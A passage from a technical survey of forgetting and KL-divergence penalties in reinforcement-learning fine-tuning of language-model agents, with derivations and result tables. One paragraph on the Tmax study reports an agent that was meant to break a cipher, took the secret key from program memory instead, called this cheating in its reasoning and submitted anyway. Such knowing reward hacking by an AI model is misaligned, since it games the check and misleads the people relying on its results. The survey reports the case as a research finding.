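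A model's test score can fall because the model has changed how it formats its answers. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore also compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with those of the starting model. The supervised model's representations had changed more than those of a GRPO model with similar accuracy. On a scale where 1 means the same structure as in the starting model, the supervised model scored 0.56 and the GRPO model 0.94.

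Language models are too expensive to train hundreds of times, so the main evidence for the link between KL divergence and forgetting comes from a toy task. A small network is given a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so for a 4 it may answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. It has also learned to recognise items of clothing, and the fall in its accuracy on clothing measures forgetting. A curve that predicts forgetting from KL divergence alone had an R² of 0.96, so it accounted for 96% of the variation between runs. No measure of change in the weights or internal activations had an R² above 0.58. For the language models, the R² for KL divergence was 0.71.

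In the toy task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which correct labels lie closest to the network's existing answers. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which suggests that staying close to the existing answers reduces forgetting. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from the solution it finds, which other methods can also reach.

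**Why on-policy training stays close.** Let $p$ be the starting distribution over answers, $S$ the set of correct answers and $p(S)$ their total probability. Rejection sampling draws answers from $p$ and discards the wrong ones, which leaves the distribution $p(\cdot \mid S)$. For any distribution $q$ that gives only correct answers,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \ln p(S).$$

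The last term is the same for every $q$, and the term before it is zero only when $q$ equals $p(\cdot \mid S)$. Of all the distributions that are always correct, rejection sampling therefore produces the one closest to $p$.

Suppose the network is shown a 4 and gives only three answers any probability. It assigns 0.1 to "0" and 0.4 to "4", which are both correct, and 0.5 to "9", which is wrong.

| Policy | "0" | "4" | "9" | Divergence from the start |
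|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rejection sampling | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always "4" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Always "0" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.30 |

All three trained policies always answer correctly, but the one trained by rejection sampling keeps the original 1:4 ratio between the correct answers and stays closest to the original policy. The last row corresponds to a supervised version of the toy task that labelled every even digit as 0.

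When rewards are 1 or 0, a policy-gradient update moves the policy towards its own rejection-sampled answers, and the next batch repeats this from the new position. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this process ends at the fully correct policy closest to the starting one if the set of possible policies has a certain geometric shape. They acknowledge that neural networks generally lack that shape, so for language models the theorem describes only a tendency.

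The lemma also makes the argument less reassuring for models that start out nearly always wrong. Even the closest solution diverges from the starting model by $-\ln p(S)$, which is 0.69 if that model is right half the time but 4.61 if it is right 1% of the time.

The two halves of the argument also use different orders of the KL divergence. The lemma puts the trained policy first, while the curve that predicts forgetting puts the starting policy first. With the starting policy first, the divergence is infinite if the trained policy never answers "9". It is 1.61 if the rejection-sampled policy answers "9" 1% of the time and 3.91 if it does so 0.01% of the time, although these two policies are almost the same. The order matters little in the toy task, where the lemma's order predicts forgetting nearly as well, with an R² of 0.93.

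### Testing the premises

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, made a similar comparison with four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle whose solution is an equation with a given result, then tested it on the other two tasks as well as on competition mathematics and two safety tests. The demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning came from a larger Llama model. The table gives changes in percentage points for the two largest models.

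| Model and training task | Supervised: new task | Supervised: other tasks | GRPO: new task | GRPO: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

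These results support the conclusion of *RL's Razor*. The GRPO runs included a KL penalty, but removing it made little difference except for the Llama models trained on IFEval. Replacing GRPO with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that uses the raw reward instead of an advantage, led to smaller gains on most tasks but similarly little forgetting.

KL divergence predicts forgetting less well across tasks. In the two smaller models, the correlation between them was 0.52, which accounts for only about 27% of the variation. Llama 1B diverged by 70.6 when GRPO trained it on Countdown and lost nothing on other tasks, while Qwen 1.5B diverged by only 3.0 in one supervised run on MMLU and lost 14 points. Pooling the tasks may exaggerate the problem, because divergence is summed over the tokens in a reply and so depends on its length. Divergence separates reinforcement learning from supervised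 fine-tuning better than it ranks the supervised runs. For the same model and task, GRPO always had both the smallest divergence and the least forgetting, but between the two kinds of supervised fine-tuning that Chen and colleagues tried, the one with the larger divergence caused more forgetting in only two of six comparisons.

**Filtering the model's own answers is not enough to preserve its other abilities.** Self-SFT, one of those two kinds, generates answers with the starting model, keeps the correct ones and trains on them for two epochs. This is rejection sampling from the starting policy, so the lemma would suggest that the trained model stays close to that policy. Yet Llama 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after Self-SFT on MMLU, compared with 0.3 points after GRPO.

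A likely reason is that the lemma describes the distribution of filtered answers, whereas Self-SFT trains on a few stored samples from that distribution. Supervised training keeps raising the probability of those samples even after the model answers every question correctly, while GRPO stops once all attempts succeed. A lower learning rate reduced the damage from Self-SFT, but then the model never reached the same accuracy on the new task, even with more epochs.

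When Chen and colleagues generated new answers at the start of each epoch, supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting and reached the same accuracy as it did with the larger model's demonstrations. Shenfeld and colleagues had also found that forgetting depends more on where the answers come from than on whether training includes wrong ones. On chemistry questions, training only on correct answers freshly sampled from the model itself preserved other abilities about as well as GRPO. A method that learned from both correct and incorrect answers from other sources caused about as much forgetting as ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

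Chen and colleagues also modelled a policy as a curve with two peaks, one for existing knowledge and one that has to move to the new task. Simulated reinforcement learning moved the second peak and left the first almost intact, while simulated supervised fine-tuning drew probability away from the first. As the new task moved further away, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting. This agrees with the lemma's minimum of $-\ln p(S)$, although a pair of bell curves is a very simple stand-in for a language model.

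Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only moderately sized models and that they don't know why divergence on a new task should damage old abilities. They also did not study online training on outputs from older versions of the policy, which is common in agent training because episodes take a long time to collect. The system in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, for example, sends new weights to the machines that run the agent after every second update and accepts attempts that are up to ten updates old. The results with answers refreshed once per epoch suggest that a small delay is harmless, but those tasks were single-turn.

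### Direct tests of instruction following

The early kitchen and household agents trained with TWOSOME and POAD kept their general language ability. But they produced only short commands, so their updates involved much less text than in current training.

Models also keep their ordinary conversational ability after short reinforcement learning runs. Chen and colleagues tested their larger models on AlpacaEval, which compares replies to everyday requests with those of GPT-4. The Llama model won 41.6% of comparisons before training and between 41.2% and 43.1% after GRPO, depending on the training task. Supervised fine-tuning reduced its win rate to 23.5% after training on IFEval, 11.6% on MMLU and 0% on Countdown. The Qwen model showed the same pattern, losing at most 1.9 points under GRPO.

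Results from mathematics training are less favourable. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three added instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or ending with a given phrase. They trained Qwen2.5 base models, which had not been instruction-tuned, on about 40,000 problems. The table shows the percentage of MathIF replies that obey every instruction, and average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks.

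| Training | 1.5B, instructions | 1.5B, mathematics | 7B, instructions | 7B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00 | 1.21 | 15.95 | 13.59 |
| Supervised | 7.86 | 4.20 | 7.86 | 23.10 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 7.86 | 12.54 | 7.62 | 32.82 |
| GRPO | 9.52 | 14.58 | 10.48 | 28.39 |
| GRPO with a format reward | 10.95 | 11.17 | 14.52 | 24.80 |

With 420 problems, differences of one or two points could be chance, so GRPO clearly reduced compliance only in the 7-billion-parameter model. Supervised fine-tuning reduced it more in that model, in line with the other comparisons. The format reward, a bonus of 0.1 for marking the reasoning correctly, came with much better compliance in the 7B model, even though it did not reward any of the tested instructions. It also came with lower mathematics accuracy. The format reward made no clear difference in two further models specialised in mathematics.

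The length of the reasoning seems to affect how well a model complies with instructions. Fu and colleagues continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with different limits on reply length. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, compliance rose from 17.14% to 19.05%, while mathematics accuracy fell from 36.13% to 28.73%. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, compliance fell to 14.29% and accuracy rose to 39.82%.

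Some of these failures may occur because the model loses track of instructions over a long text, rather than because it has forgotten how to follow them. When Fu and colleagues repeated the instructions at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer, Qwen3-32B obeyed all of them in 59.29% of cases, up from 43.81%. Training that lengthens the reasoning can therefore lower compliance without removing the underlying ability, and a test that repeats the instructions helps to distinguish lost ability from lost track of the instructions.

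### Broken system-message rules in a coding agent

Losing track of instructions is especially harmful for agents because their episodes are long and their rules usually appear once, in a system message at the beginning. The AI company Poolside trained coding agents on data that did not explicitly teach such rules, according to its Laguna report of May 2026. In over half of the agent tasks, the model received no reward because it broke a rule before the evaluation reached its code.

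Even when breaking a rule forfeits the whole reward, reinforcement learning can't correct the failure on tasks where every attempt breaks a rule, because the model learns nothing from attempts with equal rewards.

Poolside's remedy is to train the model on demonstrations before reinforcement learning. For each coding task, a generator writes additional requirements that fit the task and adds them to the system message. A stronger model then produces an example that solves the task and meets the requirements. To measure progress, another model splits each system message into separate requirements and checks the agent's work against each one. Poolside applied this check to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and tracked the share of tasks solved separately from the share of requirements met. Both improved in its experiments with the training data.

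The account includes no before-and-after scores, so the size of the effect is unknown. It is also unclear how much of the original loss came from reinforcement learning. The earlier supervised stage may have contributed, since about three quarters of its training text was coding-agent examples, and supervised fine-tuning caused more loss than reinforcement learning in every controlled comparison above. Poolside seems to have anticipated this, since about 22% of the text in that stage was unrelated to agents and served to limit forgetting. The reinforcement learning stage also included mathematics problems to preserve the model's reasoning.

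### Transfer between agent environments

An agent may also get worse at other agent tasks. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO in one environment at a time and tested them in five: WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items in a text version of Minecraft) and BabyAI (moving through a grid world). The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's change in score, in points.

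| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

Including the 3-billion-parameter model's results, 28 of the 40 scores in unfamiliar environments rose and 12 fell, mostly by a small amount. Some drops were large, however. Training in BabyAI cut the 7B model's WebShop score by nearly two thirds, from 28.59 to 10.25.

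Xi and colleagues link weak transfer to differences in the background knowledge environments require and the form of their observations and commands. BabyAI differs from WebShop on these points, since it lists the valid actions at every step and requires no knowledge of the world. But the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.30 to 28.36 and cut its ALFWorld score from 13.19 to 4.50. A mismatch between two environments can't by itself explain effects that reverse with model size. Each combination also has only one result, so chance differences between training runs could be responsible.

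These scores may understate forgetting. Training in any environment can teach habits that help in all of them, such as giving one valid command per turn. A model could lose knowledge about shopping and still score higher on WebShop because it makes fewer basic errors. When Xi and colleagues trained a model in several environments one after another, it lost little performance in the earlier ones.

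Poor performance in a changed environment is not always caused by forgetting. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested trained tool-using agents under changes such as renamed tools and altered error messages. Performance dropped whether the agents had been trained with supervised or reinforcement learning. The drop would count as forgetting only if the model had handled the same changes better before training.

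### What distinguishes the runs that forget

The source of the training data is the factor with the strongest evidence, because two teams varied it while keeping the model and task the same. Models kept their other abilities when they learned from fresh samples of their own output, but not when they learned from stored text or text from other sources. Other factors must matter too, because Fu and colleagues' 7B model and the BabyAI agent both learned from their own output and still got worse at other tasks.

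Distance from the starting model does not easily explain the BabyAI result. The 7B model already scored 67 in BabyAI, so it had comparatively little to learn there. When trained in ALFWorld, it improved from 26.56 to 92 but lost almost nothing in the other environments.

A more promising explanation is that the loss depends on whether training exercises the ability, though no one has isolated this effect. It would fit both the rule-breaking by Poolside's coding agents and the stable instruction following of *Rufus-Air*, whose tool-use training came straight after a stage devoted to instruction following. But these systems also differ in length of training and in many other ways. Longer reasoning can also weaken instruction following, as Fu and colleagues showed by changing only the limit on reply length.

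Measuring divergence only on the new task also cannot show whether a new habit stays within that task. Suppose two household agents have learned to reply in JSON, and one now does so in ordinary conversation as well. Their distributions on household prompts may be identical, and so may their divergence from the starting model, even though only one has lost the ability to hold a conversation. Measuring divergence on a fixed set of ordinary requests as well would reveal the difference early, without additional training or a reward.

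## Penalising distance from the original model

Divergence from the starting model measures how much a policy has changed, and training can also use it to limit that change. If training subtracts the divergence from the reward, the policy departs from its old behaviour only where the extra reward outweighs the penalty. This idea predates large language models and began as a way to address a problem called language drift.

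### From language drift to KL control

Language drift is a model's shift away from ordinary human language as it learns from task reward. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Object Grounding via Self-Talking* (2017) reports it in agents that hold a conversation to identify an object in an image. Interactive training raised their success rate, but drift remained the main problem even with a reward adjusted to counter it.

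Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured the drift with a translation game in which one agent translates French into English and a second translates that English into German. The first agent's reward depends on the probability the second assigns to the correct German sentence, so nothing requires the first agent's message to stay English. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation.

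| Training | French to English | French to German, through English |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Reward for the German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Also a reward for plausible English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Also a reward for matching a picture of the scene | 23.65 | 27.87 |

The task score rose by half while the English score fell by more than half. Rewarding plausible English, as scored by a separate language model trained on Wikipedia text, reversed much of that decline. But plausible English can still have the wrong meaning. Lee and colleagues give an example in which the intended message is "2 elephants and 1 lion", but "democracy is a political system" would also earn the reward.

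*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) had already used a frozen copy of the trained network as the reference model. Its networks generated melodies and text encodings of drug-like molecules. The reward for melodies came from rules of music theory, which cover only part of what makes a melody good, so the network also had to keep what it had learned from real music. The method, KL control, maximises reward minus the KL divergence from the frozen copy.

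The KL penalty differs from a reward for outputs that are probable under the copy. If the copy gives two notes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the two score equally under the rules, a reward for probability alone teaches the network to play the first note every time. The KL penalty also contains an entropy term that rewards variety, so it is lowest when the network keeps the 0.8/0.2 split.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to a pretrained language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Their reward came from a second network that predicted which texts people would prefer. They wanted the penalty to keep the policy's text varied, coherent, and close to the kind on which the reward network's predictions were valid.

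### The best policy under a penalty

For a situation $s$ and an output $y$ with reward $r(s,y)$, the penalised objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(s,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of divergence. The policy that maximises it is

$$\pi^*(y \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid s)\, e^{r(s,y)/\beta},$$

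where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, part of a course on training language models, derives this by expanding the divergence between any policy and $\pi^*$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) = \ln Z(s) - \frac{J(\pi)}{\beta}.$$

The left side is never negative, and $Z$ does not depend on the policy, so $J$ is highest when the left side is zero. This happens only if $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

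Suppose the reference model goes to the fridge with probability 0.8 and to the countertop with probability 0.2. The mug is on the countertop, so the reward is 0 for going to the fridge and 1 for going to the countertop.

| | Countertop's multiplier, $e^{1/\beta}$ | Fridge | Countertop | Divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 7.39 | 0.351 | 0.649 | 0.47 |
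| $\beta = 0.1$ | 22,026 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 | 1.61 |

With β = 0.5, even a perfectly trained agent goes to the wrong place in over a third of its attempts. A strong penalty slows learning and also changes the policy that training moves towards.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) compares KL-penalised fine-tuning to updating a belief. The reference model serves as the prior, and the exponential of the reward serves as the evidence. Outputs with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the reference model, and an output that the reference model never produces stays impossible. The penalty coefficient β strongly affects the probability of very rare outputs. If one output earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and its reference probability is one in a million, its probability under the optimal policy is 2% with β = 0.1 and 99.8% with β = 0.05.

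In practice, training can stop well short of this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap after two million sampled texts, although longer training closed most of it. The formula also assumes raw rewards. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so multiplying them all by 10 has no effect, and the same penalty coefficient can have a different effect in GRPO than in an algorithm that uses raw rewards.

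### Choices hidden in "a KL penalty"

The formula above puts the trained policy first, a direction known as reverse KL. Reverse KL only lightly penalises abandoning an action, as the earlier example of the fridge and the countertop showed. Forward KL puts the reference model first and heavily penalises the same change.

**Estimator.** Training software estimates the divergence from samples of the current policy. With $u = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid s)/\pi(y \mid s)$, two common estimators are

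$$k_1 = -\ln u, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \ln u.$$

For a policy that has moved from 0.5/0.5 to 0.9/0.1, they give the following values.

| Sampled action | $k_1$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fridge (now 0.9) | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Countertop (now 0.1) | −1.61 | 2.39 |
| Average over many samples | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Both averages equal the reverse KL. A single $k_1$ value can be negative, whereas $k_3$ never is.

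**Reward or loss.** Ziegler and colleagues subtract $\beta k_1$ from the reward. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) remarks on an oddity of this common arrangement, which is that the reward now depends on the model. GRPO instead adds $\beta k_3$ to the loss and differentiates it directly. The two placements sound interchangeable, but they push the policy differently. In the reward, $k_1$ produces the gradient of the reverse KL on average. In the loss, its average gradient is zero, so it would not restrain the policy at all. For $k_3$ in the loss, with fresh samples,

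$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla k_3] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[(1-u)\nabla \ln \pi] = -\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\nabla \ln \pi] = \nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi),$$

which is the gradient of the forward KL. GRPO's penalty therefore has the value of one divergence and the average gradient of the other. In practice the difference can stay hidden. If the countertop's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.001, nearly all of the pull back towards it comes from the one sample in a thousand that goes there, and most batches contain no such sample.

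A KL penalty in the reward also interacts with GRPO's rescaling, as a format penalty does. If all eight attempts at a task succeed, rescaling turns small differences in their KL penalties into full-sized advantages. The total penalty also grows with episode length. With a divergence of 0.01 per token and β = 0.01, the penalty reduces the reward by 0.03 for a single reply of 300 tokens, but by 0.6 for an episode with 20 such replies, which is more than half the reward of 1 for success. Averaging the penalty over tokens in the loss avoids this.

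**Fixed or adaptive coefficient.** Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference model. In some experiments they therefore set a target divergence and adjusted β by at most 2% per step, raising it when the policy was too far from the reference and lowering it when the policy was too close. According to Lambert, practitioners have since returned to a small fixed coefficient or none.

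**Fixed or reset reference.** Some training schemes periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. Jaques and colleagues describe an early algorithm of this kind, which penalised distance from the previous iteration's policy. Resets weaken the overall restraint, even though the penalty in each period looks moderate. If training reaches the optimum before each reset, every period multiplies an output's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, so $n$ periods with coefficient β end at the same policy as one period with β/n. Five periods with β = 0.5 would take the agent with the mug to the last row of the table, with a 99.98% chance of choosing the countertop.

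### Comparing divergences

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the direction matters. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL database queries on the Bird benchmark, then tested it on Bird, on the Spider SQL benchmark, and on mathematics. The 16-attempt columns count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct, which shows whether the model has kept a range of solutions. The mathematics column averages six benchmarks, each with 8 to 64 attempts per problem.

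| Training | Bird, 1 attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 1 attempt | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.2 | 60.1 | 69.1 | 75.4 | 80.1 | 57.9 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

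Reverse KL helped to preserve the range of solutions on Bird but not on Spider, and the model's mathematics score fell further than it did with no penalty. Forward KL kept the mathematics score intact. Li and colleagues illustrated the proposed reason in a smaller experiment, using a starting model built to write SQL in several styles. After training with reverse KL, the model used only one style, while training with forward KL preserved several.

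The runs differ in more than the direction of the KL penalty, however. The forward-KL method first finds the problems that the starting model already solves in at least six of eight attempts. It applies the penalty only to those problems, using one stored correct answer for each, and trains on the rest without a penalty. Minimising forward KL on these answers, which the starting model produced, amounts to supervised training on them.

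The α-divergences help to separate the two explanations because they lie between reverse and forward KL, approaching forward KL as α increases. On Spider, the 16-attempt score rises steadily with α, from 80.1 at 0.2 to 82.5 at 0.5 and 83.6 at 0.8, as expected if the direction of the KL causes the improvement. In mathematics, α = 0.2 already achieves most of the improvement over reverse KL, which suggests that much of it comes from the rehearsal itself.

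The harm from reverse KL also depends on the model. When Li and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, Llama averaged 49.6 with reverse KL and 51.8 with GRPO without a penalty. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged about the same with reverse KL (68.0) as without a penalty (67.7), and both averages were above the untrained model's 65.4. Forward KL did better than either, with 54.4 for Llama and 70.4 for Qwen.

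### What the penalty protects

The most direct argument for a penalty is that some runs fail without one. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), removing the penalty easily led to collapse, and a coefficient of only 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. A coefficient this small barely changes the optimum, so it must work by changing the path of training. It may help when all attempts at a task earn the same reward, because the penalty is then the only term that changes the policy.

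A penalty can also limit how far a policy exploits errors in its reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, found that people rated the model's replies poorly with a penalty coefficient β of 0 or 2, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02. A more accurate reward model needs a weaker penalty. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a policy trained against a 13-billion-parameter reward model got much worse as β shrank, while one trained against a 70-billion-parameter reward model was more robust and did better at a smaller β.

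*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) questions whether the penalty itself protects the policy. The researchers trained policies against a learned reward and scored them with a separate "gold" reward model that stood in for the true goal. Policies that had moved equally far from the original model got the same gold score whatever the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

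Agents usually earn their reward by passing an automatic check. Lambert considers such checks much harder to exploit than a learned reward, but they can be weak. For *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated 14,601 tasks for agents that work in a computer terminal, and a language model judged 76.4% of the checks too weak to enforce a correct solution. The researchers repaired most of these before training their final models. In one later test, an agent trained without a KL penalty was supposed to break a cipher but instead imported the secret key from the program's memory. The agent called this cheating in its reasoning but submitted the answer anyway, and it scored 0. It is unknown whether a KL penalty would have prevented this.

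### What it costs

A penalty can hold back a useful change because, at the optimum, an action that the reference model rarely takes needs a large reward to become common. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) studied this in *Ignore the KL Penalty!* with a small model that learns arithmetic. Whether an answer was correct depended largely on a few critical tokens, and the model most needed to explore at those tokens. They weakened the penalty where the reference model was uncertain, which made learning more efficient. This change would not help an agent whose reference model is confidently wrong.

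The penalty also does not distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. Suppose the reference model writes "the cabinet holds no mug" 90% of the time and "there is no mug in the cabinet" 10% of the time, and training swaps the two frequencies. The divergence is 1.76. It is also 1.76 if the model used to open the right drawer 90% of the time and now opens the wrong one 90% of the time. When every token has equal weight, most of the penalty serves to preserve the wording of the reasoning.

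Another weakness is that the penalty applies only in situations the agent visits during training, which is why the NetHack agent struggled to keep its box-pushing skill. An agent trained on household tasks never receives an ordinary request for a numbered list, so the penalty protects its response to such a request only through the weights that both kinds of task share.

### Regularising the input instead

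Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*, propose leaving the replies unconstrained and penalising a different kind of drift. A language model gives a probability to every text, including the prompts it receives:

$$\rho_\theta(q) = \prod_t P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are the tokens of prompt $q$. Ordinary reinforcement learning never trains the model to predict its prompts, but the shared weights change these probabilities anyway. In one GRPO run, the divergence over prompts rose steadily while the penalty held the divergence over replies nearly flat.

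Zhou and colleagues' method, ERPO, replaces the usual penalty with one on the prompt probabilities, called Query-KL. It also gives more weight to prompts that are typical under the reference model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,500 mathematics problems for 240 updates. The table shows the divergences each method reached and its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark, averaged over sampling temperatures up to 1.0 (a higher temperature makes sampling more random).

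| Training | Accuracy | Divergence over prompts | Divergence over replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | – | – |
| GRPO with the usual penalty | 68.8 | 0.968 | 0.060 |
| GRPO with Query-KL | 80.9 | 0.004 | 0.100 |
| ERPO (Query-KL and prompt weights) | 78.7 | 0.083 | 0.073 |

The replies stayed close to the reference model even without a penalty on them, so holding the prompt probabilities steady seems to keep the rest of the model from drifting too. The effect resembles rehearsal, because the model has to preserve its predictions on text it did not write. With neither KL term, training failed to converge.

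The size of the advantage is less certain. Raising the number of attempts per problem from eight to 16 shrank ERPO's lead over GRPO from ten points to less than three (77.8 against 75.2). Halving ERPO's coefficient cut its accuracy to 59.9, below GRPO's. In runs of 1,000 updates, ERPO deteriorated much less than GRPO but could still collapse. Zhou and colleagues worked mainly with mathematics and Qwen models. Most of what an agent reads is output from its environment, so anyone applying the idea to agents would have to choose which parts of that text to hold steady.

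### Multi-turn agents and current practice

Several laboratories have dropped the penalty. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. Many developers of reasoning models had dropped the penalty before agents became the focus. Lambert also shows a healthy run of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model without a penalty. Over about a million episodes, its divergence rose and then fluctuated while the reward kept increasing.

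Few studies directly compare training with and without the penalty in multi-turn agents, and their results on stability conflict. Ivison and colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the overall reward, so their final recipe sets β to 0. They report this result only briefly, without scores. In RAGEN, by contrast, removing the penalty delayed collapse and raised peak success. A penalty does not always prevent collapse, since the Llama agent that fell to 0% on WebShop was trained with one.

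Dropping the penalty did not cause obvious forgetting in Ivison and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter agent. After the agent trained on terminal tasks, its score rose from 44.0% to 53.5% on SWE-bench Verified and from 73.3% to 91.1% on competition mathematics, which it solved using the terminal. Both tests measure skills close to those it had practised, so the results are weak evidence about its ability to hold an ordinary conversation.

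The remaining instability grew with the number of turns, from none in pilot runs with fewer than five turns to more severe instability after ten. Ivison and colleagues attribute part of it to small numerical differences between the software that generates the agent's text and the software that computes the updates. A penalty based on the original model addresses this problem only indirectly, because it compares the policy with a model that may be hundreds of updates old rather than with the one that produced the data.

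## Keeping the step from reasoning to action unchanged

An ordinary KL penalty mostly preserves the wording of the reasoning. In September 2025, Jiao and colleagues proposed Thought-Centric Preference Optimization (TCPO), which instead changes the reasoning and penalises changes to the step from reasoning to action. The penalty is called the action policy consistency (APC) term.

The premise is that a pretrained model already picks suitable commands once it has reasoned well, so its mistakes mostly start in the reasoning. An agent that concludes that the mug is probably on the countertop will go to the countertop without further training, but it has to learn where mugs are. If training also changes how commands follow from reasoning, it may break a skill the model already had. Jiao and colleagues report this problem in their agent, which after 2,000 training steps without APC often wrote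 plausible reasoning followed by an unrelated, invalid command.

### Whether the reasoning settles the action

The probabilities that Zhai and colleagues measured give the premise some support. Once their model had written its reasoning, its commands were close to certain in the card games and fairly probable in ALFWorld. But the prompt is also part of the model's input when it writes the command, so a near-certain command might not depend on the reasoning.

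Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tested directly how reasoning influences action. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b navigate a text grid, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a direction at once. The action that the agent eventually took had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. When the researchers moved unfinished reasoning from one decision to another, the forced action followed the transplanted text. In this model, the reasoning therefore controls the action, as TCPO requires.

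In the same experiments, however, the preferred direction typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, so much of the text came after the choice. Okcu and colleagues also describe three failures in which the agent walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, in a separate query, that the way was blocked.

### Direct preference optimization

TCPO learns from pairs of replies, one better than the other, using direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each output's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by $Z(s)$. Solving that formula for the reward gives

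$$r(s,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid s)} + \beta \ln Z(s).$$

An output's reward therefore depends on how much more probable the best policy makes it than the reference model did, plus a term that is the same for every output in that situation. DPO then assumes that the better output $y_w$ wins a comparison with the worse output $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The $Z(s)$ terms cancel in the subtraction, which leaves the loss

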